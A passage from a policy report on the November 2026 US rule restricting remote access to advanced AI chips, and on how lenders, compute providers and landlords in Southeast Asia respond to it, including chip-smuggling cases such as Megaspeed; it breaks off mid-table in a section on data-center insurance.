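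| Before certain payments | Compare the parties with a shorter list of the most restricted names | Holding the payment until the bank knows the export is lawful |

The warning signs include a customer who will not say who the end user is, a last-minute change to a payment's route, and an address shared with a company on a restricted list. BIS recommended that banks screen cross-border payments in real time when the payments are likely to be connected with exports from the United States, but it did not generally expect them to screen every transaction this way.

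This approach suits a bank that handles millions of payments and sees only a few lines of text about each. A lender to a data center makes a few very large payments, has months to examine each one, and receives far more information, including customer contracts. This makes the lender a better gatekeeper, but it also makes it harder for the lender to claim ignorance, since a bank knows about a Chinese tenant if the contract behind its loan names one.

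In May 2025, BIS issued three notices specifically about AI chips. The first listed warning signs for chip sellers, such as a buyer founded after the controls began in October 2022, or a data center that can't show it has the power and cooling to run the chips. In the second, BIS warned that a seller might need a license to supply a cloud company if the seller knew the company would train AI models for Chinese customers in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In the third, BIS said Chinese firms had probably made Huawei's Ascend chips in breach of US controls, so buying, financing or using them could violate General Prohibition 10 even though they came from China.

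BIS's best-known cases under the prohibition have been against airlines and exporters. There had been no prominent case against a bank for financing AI chips before the loan delays of 2026, so lenders had no example comparable to the BNP Paribas penalty. Chinese and Turkish banks had similarly pulled back after the December 2023 order on Russia's suppliers, before the United States had used the order against any of them.

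### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in 2009 and 2014 that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule narrows that position but keeps part of it. The US Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

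The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule's two main license requirements for data centers. One depends on the data center's customers. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000.

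The other requirement depends on the destination country. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with a U.S. headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports.

The customer requirement has its own exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show users of shopping sites and social media. BIS says these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose main product depends on recommendations, but it also means lenders have to consider whether a tenant's use qualifies. A data center's owner may not be able to tell whether a tenant is ranking videos or training a language model, and the same chips can do both.

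The table applies the two requirements to some hypothetical data centers.

| Data center | Customers | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's site in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | No, with reporting |
| Malaysian company's site in Malaysia | Malaysian banks | Yes, because of the country |
| American company's site in South Korea | A Chinese AI developer renting 2,000 H100s | Yes, because of the customer |
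| South Korean company's site in South Korea | A Chinese AI developer renting 500 H100s | No |
| South Korean company's site in South Korea | A Chinese shopping site using 2,000 H100s for recommendations | No |

A data center can also come under the rule after it has its chips. If it starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. A bank that checked a borrower carefully before making a five-year loan can therefore end up lending to a violator in the third year because of one new tenant.

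Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that keep supplying them without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case and is accepting comments on the rule until January 19.

The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip purchases. Banks in Malaysia or Singapore therefore have to consider how their own regulators, as well as American ones, would view a loan linked to evasion.

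### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a data center could supply up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a license under the customer test.

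It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers each perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 40,000 TPP. Three hundred of them add up to 12,000,000 TPP, and Nvidia sells them in racks of 72, so the fifth rack would exceed the threshold.

A group of 759 H100s would be a small part of a modern data center. H100s usually come eight to a server, and each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the group would need about one megawatt before cooling. Running for a year at 40% of their top speed, these chips would still perform about 10²⁵ operations, the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. The largest developers use far more than that.

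Operators cannot easily stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single unit. An operator with four Chinese customers, each renting 200 H100s, would supply 3.2 million TPP to each and 12.7 million in total. The threshold refers to aggregate computing power, so a cautious lender would use the total. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

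The lender also has to find out who the customers are. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to check for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a foreign data center cannot or will not disclose its ownership, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). A borrower that hides its ownership may therefore find that nobody will sell it chips, unlike shadow tankers, which can still find cargo.

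### What happened to the loans

The reports name or describe six affected loans, worth about $11.5 billion if each reaches its full size.

| Borrower | Loan | Location and customers | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | Up to $6.6 billion | Malaysia; clients include ByteDance | Two banks added an export clause; some lenders are waiting |
| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Indonesia; its own cloud service | Signed in September but undrawn; resale to other lenders has stalled |
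| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | South Korea; the social media company Xiaohongshu | Lenders are asking whether it needs a license |
| Aolani | $480 million | Singapore-based; does business with ByteDance | Several banks are reassessing it |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia; customers include Alibaba | One bank declined to join |
| Unnamed data center | $300 million | Thailand | One fund withdrew |

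Lenders had not canceled any of these loans by the end of November. They had delayed some and asked for different terms on others, and in two cases a single lender had dropped out. These responses affect a borrower very differently.

Bridge's draft loan is the clearest example of new terms. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and the Entity List, which names companies that need a license to receive American technology. A breach could let the banks declare a default, according to *Citi and JPMorgan reportedly add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. The clause is more specific than the usual sanctions terms, and CoreWeave's May loan has no separate clause on export controls.

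The two banks had a particular reason to be careful with Bridge, which used to sell computing capacity to Megaspeed, a company under US investigation for alleged chip smuggling. Bridge told its lenders in February that it had replaced Megaspeed with another customer. The banks' New York head offices made the decision about the clause, and news of it came out a day before the rule took effect, so the clause was not simply a response to the final text.

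The clause is useful to the banks mainly after something has gone wrong. It resembles the sanctions clauses in ship insurance, since it leaves the checking to the borrower. It would not protect a bank that ignored obvious signs of a violation, because the definition of knowledge covers people who avoid learning the facts.

Lenders can be stricter by checking for a license before paying out a loan. Manoj Purush, who manages the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to show a US license before they can draw money to buy chips. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), which carries the story, adds that data center operators may ask customers to identify who will use the computing power, report changes in ownership or use, and help with license applications. If lenders insisted on all of these, they would have most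 of what they need to enforce the rule through the loan.

Zankore shows how a license problem can hold up a loan that banks have already signed. Its owners include the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia, and it plans to reach one gigawatt of capacity in three years. In September, Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank agreed to lend it up to $3.1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). Natixis took part of the loan's structure from the oil and metals trades, where banks lend to a producer against its future exports (Gonçalves, 2026, *Natixis applies commodity trade finance structure to US$3.1bn Zankore AI loan*). That structure depends on the borrower having something to sell, and Zankore can't sell computing power without chips.

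The banks are now asking Zankore whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and whether it can rent them out remotely from there. They are also considering what would happen if the United States delayed, denied or withdrew a license. Zankore has not drawn any of the money. Its chips need a license simply because they are going to Indonesia, so turning away Chinese customers might help its application but would not remove the requirement.

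PaleBlueDot is based in Palo Alto and its site is in South Korea, which is not one of the five listed countries, so the country requirement does not affect it. But the site is meant to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese company, and lenders are asking whether that alone requires a license. The answer may depend on how many chips Xiaohongshu would use and whether its work counts as a commercial recommender system. The money would come from private credit investors, possibly including Brookfield, which suggests that caution has spread beyond banks.

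One bank's refusal to join the $372 million Digital Halo loan may not have harmed the borrower yet, because other banks had fully underwritten it. They had promised the whole amount and planned to sell parts of it later. When a buyer drops out, the underwriting banks keep more of the risk, which gives them a stronger reason to enforce the loan's conditions and less room to make another loan.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had a problem similar to the one with the Thai loan. It had been arranging to pass the risk of about $1 billion of loans to investors, and the rule slowed the deal, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). The same report says that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, suspended its plan to list its shares in the United States. A lender that can't sell its loans or the risk attached to them soon becomes more selective, even if it is comfortable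 with the loans it already holds.

Aolani came closest to losing its loan, which DBS was also leading. Bloomberg reported on November 18 that the deal had frozen while five lenders discussed pulling out. A week later, it described the situation as a reassessment by multiple banks.

Delays can still seriously harm borrowers. Singapore bankers warned that lending for GPUs in Southeast Asia could slow by six to twelve months. In the earlier example of a data center waiting for its license, a twelve-month delay would cost the company about $50 million. Two people told Reuters that if the license never comes, lenders may cancel a signed loan that the borrower has not yet drawn. The borrower could then also lose its main customer and still owe money for power, construction and the building loan.

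### Fear of penalties or fear of losing money

A bank might hold back a loan because it fears punishment under General Prohibition 10, or because it expects the borrower to fail. The reason matters for policy. A bank that worries only about repayment will not lend to a data center that can't get its chips. But if the chips have arrived and a hidden Chinese tenant is paying the rent, that bank has a reason to ignore the tenant's identity, and only the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to investigate.

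Zankore's difficulties began before the rule. *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five banks had hoped to finish selling parts of the loan by the end of October and missed that date. Nvidia had agreed to buy up to 100 megawatts of unsold computing power for six years, but the two sides had not settled the terms, according to *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (Hindustan Times, 2026). An investor considering the loan in October therefore faced ordinary credit risk, because the start-up was not yet operating and Nvidia's commitment was not yet in writing. The rule then added another reason to wait, and nobody outside the deal can say which reason is now delaying it.

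The best evidence that banks fear penalties is the difference between American banks and the others. In mid-November, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders told Bloomberg that their firms had not changed their loan terms and that American banks faced more risk if things went wrong. Lenders to the same borrower share the same risk of not being repaid, so if only the American ones want an export clause, their greater exposure to American law is the most likely explanation.

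That comparison is limited because Bridge is one loan and the bankers spoke before the rule took effect. A week later, more than a dozen bankers told Bloomberg that their teams were waiting for answers about how the rule would affect borrowers. Standard Chartered and Singapore's major banks had joined Citigroup in a broad review of their data center clients. Both accounts can be true, since a bank can delay lending without changing its standard terms. They suggest that American banks added the new clause because they feared penalties, while the wider delay came more from doubts about licenses.

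The rule also caused the doubts about licenses. A European bank could work out that a borrower without chips would have no income, so BIS did not have to threaten the bank to make it cautious. The policy therefore affected lenders more than its formal reach over banks suggests, including those with little American business, who had less to fear from General Prohibition 10. But this effect depends on the license, so it ends once a project has its chips.

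Some of the caution may simply be lenders waiting for more information. A trade truce between the United States and China expires on January 10, the comment period closes on January 19, and existing providers have until mid-February to get their licenses. A bank that waits three months will know much more and will lose little. But analysts at S&P Global Ratings wrote on November 24 that lenders would probably stay cautious even if the United States reversed the rule, because they had seen how far American policy could reach.

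Market-wide totals are weak evidence of the rule's effect so far. Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January 1 and December 2, 45% more than in 2025 and the highest annual total since 2021. But the rule was in force for only the last two weeks of that period, and banks agreed most of those loans when renting chips to Chinese companies was still legal. The total therefore shows how much lending the rule could affect, not how much has continued under it. Data on new loans in the first half of 2027 will be better evidence, especially if they separate licensed projects from those that don't need a license. If banks lend readily to licensed projects, the delays were mostly about credit. If they avoid even projects that clearly need no license, that would point to over-compliance.

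### Who else could lend

Lenders have more influence over data centers in Southeast Asia than in the United States. Companies build 48% of US capacity for themselves, but only 16% of capacity in Southeast Asia. Firms that rent out space own the other 84%, and bank loans are their main source of money. These figures come from *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), an analysis by an economist at Natixis, one of Zankore's lenders.

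Banks have arranged $48 billion in syndicated loans for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Southeast Asian banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%. The remaining 38% includes American, Japanese and other lenders, as well as any that Garcia Herrero could not identify. American banks therefore provided at most 38%, so the United States cannot stop this lending by restricting only its own banks.

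It is harder to tell who would lend to projects that serve Chinese companies. The data include only $3.6 billion in loans to projects with mostly Chinese owners and tenants, where Chinese and Southeast Asian banks have relatively high exposure. Garcia Herrero attributes the low figure to scarce information, which is plausible because tenants are often secret. She estimates that 32% of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China based on known owners and tenants, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese.

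ByteDance's September loan shows how much Chinese banks can supply when they lend to the tenant instead. The company initially sought $20 billion, received more than $30 billion of orders and borrowed $29.6 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of the loan, or 64%, and ByteDance reportedly wanted the money for data centers in Southeast Asia. The Chinese banks' share was almost three times the size of Bridge's entire $6.6 billion loan.

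ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan came before the rule. Citigroup and JPMorgan, the American banks that later wanted an export clause from Bridge, were among its coordinators, according to The News International's *TikTok owner ByteDance finalizes $29.6 billion loan amid AI growth drive* (2026). Lenders other than Chinese banks provided $10.7 billion. If those lenders withdrew, Chinese banks might have to provide that share too, although they can also lend in yuan, which would probably be cheaper for ByteDance.

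A Chinese bank can replace a Western lender on a data center in Malaysia, but new American chips for the site would still need a US license. Russian oil was different, because a tanker with a Russian insurer could load the same cargo as before. The nearest equivalent for a data center would be to use Chinese chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that the leading ones, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55% to 75% below the H100, and they are already scarce in China. Financing Huawei's Ascend chips could also breach General Prohibition 10, if BIS still holds the view in its May 2025 notice, though a Chinese bank with little American business may not care.

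Chinese money would be most useful to data centers that already have their American chips. Their operators don't need new exports, so they would only need a lender willing to take over the loan if a Western bank wants to leave. The stated penalty for continuing to serve Chinese companies without a license after February is future export restrictions, which will worry operators that plan to expand much more than those that don't. A large amount of computing power may be in this position. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that China rents 23% of its computing power abroad, and about two-thirds of that demand goes to Southeast Asia, or roughly 15% of China's total. If a Chinese bank refinanced one of these sites, the Western lender would stop receiving the site's rack serial numbers, customer contracts and quarterly reports.

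## Companies that rent out AI chips

A lender learns who uses a data center's chips mainly from the borrower's reports. The company that rents out the chips deals with the users directly and can sometimes cut them off within minutes. How much the company knows and can do depends on whether it rents out machines, computing power over a network, or only space and electricity for someone else's machines.

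### Machines, computing power or space

A machine lessor buys servers and delivers them to the customer that leases them. A compute provider keeps the servers in a data center that it owns or rents, and its customers log in over a network. CoreWeave and most other neoclouds work this way. A data center landlord supplies a building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own chips.

| | Machine lessor | Compute provider | Data center landlord |
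|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | The lessor, often with an option for the customer to buy | Usually the provider, with a lender's claim on them | The tenant, or whoever leased them to the tenant |
| Whom it can identify | The company that signs the lease | The account holder | The tenant, but not the tenant's customers |
| What it sees of the work | Usually nothing after delivery | How many chips run, for how long and how hard | Electricity use, deliveries and visitors |
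| How it can stop the work | Repossess the machines through a court | Close the account | Cut the power or end the lease |

After delivery, a company that leases out machines has little control over them, much like the owners of the planes left in Russia. It could keep some control by requiring the servers to run software that stops working unless the lessor renews it, but many customers lease their own machines to keep others out. A landlord could cut the electricity, but that would stop all of the tenant's customers, including the lawful ones. Only the compute provider can cut off a single customer while keeping the chips.

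Several of these businesses can be involved in supplying the same chips. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore neocloud Megaspeed, imports its own servers and uses them in rented data centers (Tan 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). The landlord knows Speedmatrix, and Speedmatrix knows its own customer, but that customer may have customers too. If each firm checks only the next one in the chain, there may be no one who knows both where the chips are and who uses them.

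### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues proposed enlisting compute providers in four roles. As securers, providers would protect customers' AI models from theft. As record keepers, they would track who used how much computing power, so that investigators could later link a harmful model to a company. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of what customers tell regulators, such as whether a training run passed a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would restrict service to customers who break the rules.

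Record keeping and identity checks are the easiest measures to start with, because providers already collect much of the data for billing. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require American providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues warned that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight unless other governments adopted similar rules.

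Ansari accepts that providers can act as intermediaries but doubts that checks designed for training will work when people use a finished model. A company that trains a large model rents many chips for months under a negotiated contract. Users of a finished model send millions of small requests, often automatically, and a determined user can spread them over many accounts. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI in use and finds that commercial technology already supports 15 of them. But this assumes that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state.

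Published models are even harder to control. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Users can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, and remove its safeguards. A provider can close the account of someone who runs such a model on rented chips, but it cannot control a copy on the user's own computer.

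These criticisms are strongest against rules about what a model may do. The US rule of November 2026 instead limits how much computing power Chinese companies can obtain. A Chinese company needs many chips to serve millions of people, whether it uses an open model or its own, so it is still useful for the provider to check who the customer is.

### Checking the customer in a large rental

Suppose a two-year-old company in Singapore asks to rent 2,048 of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers from a Malaysian provider for three years. At 40,000 TPP each, the chips total about 82 million TPP, almost seven times the 12 million limit on supplying Chinese companies without a license. The provider has a large contract at stake and good reason to spend a few weeks on know-your-customer checks.

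The provider should first find out who owns the company. The shareholders listed in a company register may hold their shares for someone else, so the provider has to trace ownership to the people or parent company in control. It should also ask where the directors live and what the company was before. Nvidia concluded that Megaspeed belonged to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. A New York Times investigation, reposted by World Trade Scanner as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), found that Megaspeed had been the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company part-owned by the Chinese government, and that its director was based in Shanghai. Nvidia may have been right about the shareholders, but that did not establish who had influence over the company.

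To identify the end user, the provider can then ask for the customer's own contracts, the names of the people who will log in, and the source of the money. A start-up that pays a very large deposit probably got the money from someone else, possibly the company that will use the chips.

The provider then compares the amount of compute with the customer's explanation. A company with ten employees and no published model has no obvious need for 2,048 of Nvidia's best chips. It may plan to resell the capacity, which is a normal business, but then the provider has not checked the companies that will use the chips. The contract can ban resale, or allow it only if the customer names each buyer and lets an auditor inspect the list. It should also let the provider suspend service if the customer's owners change, because a check made at signing is soon out of date.

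A false answer may still get through, but punishing the customer who gave it can help. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over Nvidia chips. They had allegedly misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up, in deals worth about $390 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the case was linked to investigations into whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips.

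### What use records reveal

A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has done without reading the customer's data. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached, and the time they ran. The 2,048 chips in the example can each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would perform about 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days and pass the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ in less than two months.

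Usage patterns also help show what the chips are being used for. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between servers. When a model is served to the public, chip use usually rises and falls with the users' day, and groups of servers can work independently. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to use billing data and basic hardware measurements to tell these workloads apart.

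If a customer splits its work among several providers, each provider's records cover only part of it. A provider cannot learn what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", in which hardware keeps data secret during processing, might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest. The records may also not show that a customer has disguised a language model as a commercial recommender system, a type of model that the new American rule exempts.

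### Location checks and remote shut-off

The owner of a chip can check roughly where it is by timing a message. A computer at a known place in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. A chip just across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor can reply in a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, needs at least 38 for the round trip. Someone could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the key. Disconnecting the chip also prevents a reply, but the missing reply would be a reason to inspect the site.

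Inspectors can't easily get the same assurance from visits. In a March 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, of helping to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count, and these could not have answered a message because dummies have no keys.

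Location checks would help machine lessors, lenders and Nvidia most, since a compute provider that runs its own data center already knows where its chips are. The checks would not show who is logging in, so chips in Johor rented to a Chinese company would pass.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. BIS has since restricted remote access through its own regulations, but it could loosen those more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

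Nvidia opposes building a remote off switch into its chips, arguing that hackers could use it too. Foreign buyers would also have reason to avoid chips that another government could disable. A compute provider can avoid these problems because it can cut off a customer by closing an account on machines it already controls.

### How smugglers use rentals and front companies

Smugglers need a buyer who looks legitimate, and a company that rents out computing power has an obvious reason to order thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that sales through distributors and server makers make chips hard to track after they leave Nvidia. Smugglers have misstated the contents of shipments, bought through shell companies, and removed chips from servers after inspections. DeepSeek has been accused of using "ghost" data centers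 in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then moving the GPUs elsewhere.

In October 2025 Hao Global, a small company in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Others charged in the same operation allegedly relabeled chips with the name of an invented company.

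The following month, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged front company, Janford Realtor, was supposedly in real estate but never took part in a property deal. The group received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. Agents stopped two further shipments, which included ten supercomputers containing H100s.

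Prosecutors describe no bank loan in either case, so a lender's conditions would probably not have stopped the schemes. A bank handling the wire transfers had a better chance, because BIS asks banks to look for mismatches such as a property company that receives millions from China and buys computer chips.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. That is a small number if the experts cited by the New York Times are right that smugglers have moved perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

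### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the largest known case of a neocloud under suspicion. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), it was formed in 2023, won Nvidia's approval as a partner within four days, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, imported nearly $2 billion of Nvidia hardware in about a year from mid-2024. Most of it came through Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. The blacklisting did not cover Aivres, so it could still buy Nvidia's chips freely.

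| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| July 2025 | Speedmatrix records an $804 million order from Aivres for systems using Nvidia's GB300 chips |
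| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million |
| November 23, 2026 | The United States puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List |

*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes internal records of the July order. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Malaysian trade records of the November imports. The order and the imports probably involve the same chips. The order was for 249 "computing modules", and their price suggests full racks of 72 chips. That would make 17,928 chips at about $45,000 each, the same price as the imported chips. If they are the same chips, Megaspeed ordered them a month after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and received them through a supplier despite Nvidia's list.

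The records also suggest that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was paying for much of the hardware. Apex, a Singapore company it owns, agreed to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 more. That is about $3.45 million per system, or nine-tenths of what Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 system and its extra components. The two sets of systems may not be identical, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead. On those figures, though, Alibaba would have put up most of the price of the hardware while Megaspeed held title to it. A neocloud with such a customer has little need for bank loans, so lenders would have had no chance to check it. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, reported a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed in November.

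Renting chips to Alibaba from Malaysia was not in itself illegal in 2025. Investigators also suspected Megaspeed of sending chips into China, which would have been illegal, but the public evidence that it did so is incomplete. Cotton (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary that American officials had found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Unopened chips are easy to move, but these may have been waiting to be installed. A Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today says that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. That link alone does not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

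Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations", and it stands by that statement, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Malaysia has since denied clearing the company. Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026) reports that Megaspeed says Huang has had no role there since that month, though Singapore says she downplayed her role. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to count its GPUs and review its compliance, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

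Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in October 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs (ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026)). Bloomberg then found that Nvidia had given American officials a count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The shortfall suggests that Nvidia did not know how many of its chips Megaspeed had, but it does not prove that chips went to China. Jensen Huang also admitted a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation.

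Accounts of the investigation also differ, though both could be true. The two departments' joint statement says the Justice Department took the lead on the criminal case after the June 2025 inspection. It announced no charges against Megaspeed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025. According to that report, some officials feared the email could taint the case, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause.

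BIS did not need to prove a crime to blacklist Megaspeed. Its rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Alibaba's unit Apex is also on the list. Officials will presume denial of any license application to supply the seven companies.

The Commerce Department, not the private firms, noticed the suspicious activity, and Nvidia stopped selling only after investigators had asked for its records. Any one landlord would have found it hard to account for all the servers. Speedmatrix's largest orders for H100 and H200 servers totaled 6,516 machines, which would draw up to 65 megawatts before cooling. It rented 18 megawatts from the data center operator DayOne, which could not tell from its own meters whether the other servers were running elsewhere. Someone with both the sales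 records and the leases could have compared the power the servers needed with the power Speedmatrix rented.

### Idle chips and penalties

A compute provider has a strong reason not to ask customers too many questions, because chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them. The data center in the earlier loan example has $1 billion of chips and brings in $36 million a month in rent. A customer who wants a tenth of its capacity would pay $3.6 million a month, while the chips set aside for that customer lose about $46,000 of value a day.

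If the provider refuses a doubtful customer and finds another within three months, it loses about $11 million in rent. The maximum civil penalty is $200 million if regulators count the $100 million of chips, so refusing is cheaper if the provider thinks the chance of that penalty is above roughly 5%. But if it finds no other customer for the contract's five years, refusing costs it $168 million in income after running costs, and the chance would have to be above 84% for refusing to be cheaper. The same penalty therefore deters far less when GPUs are plentiful than when customers are queuing for them. Blacklisting can be much worse than a fine, because a provider that cannot buy new chips cannot keep up with its competitors.

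Landlords face a similar choice, though usually with less at stake in any one tenant. On November 24, a day after the blacklisting, DayOne began telling its lenders that it was cutting ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026), citing Bloomberg. That day Malaysia also said it would advise data center operators not to host or serve the listed companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Speedmatrix accounted for less than 1% of DayOne's contracted capacity, and DayOne needs lenders and still hopes to list its shares in the United States, according to Faisal's *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (2026). DayOne would find it much harder to drop ByteDance, its largest customer.

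DayOne gave itself 90 days to end its relationship with Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix owns its servers, so when it leaves it can take them to another data center, possibly in another country. Malaysia's trade ministry has been regularly checking the data centers that Speedmatrix occupies, and those checks may end just as the chips begin to move. DayOne could reduce that risk by giving the ministry the serial numbers and destination of every server that leaves the building.

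## Insurers of data centers and of AI risks

Lenders rarely finance a data center without insurance, so insurers have some say over which ones get built. Insurers use that influence to reduce damage from fire, storms and water, but they have little reason to ask who rents the chips. Other insurers cover harm that AI systems cause, and researchers disagree about whether this coverage makes buyers more careful.

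### The policies a data center buys

A data center needs different cover while it is under construction and after it opens.

| Policy | What it pays for |
|---|---|
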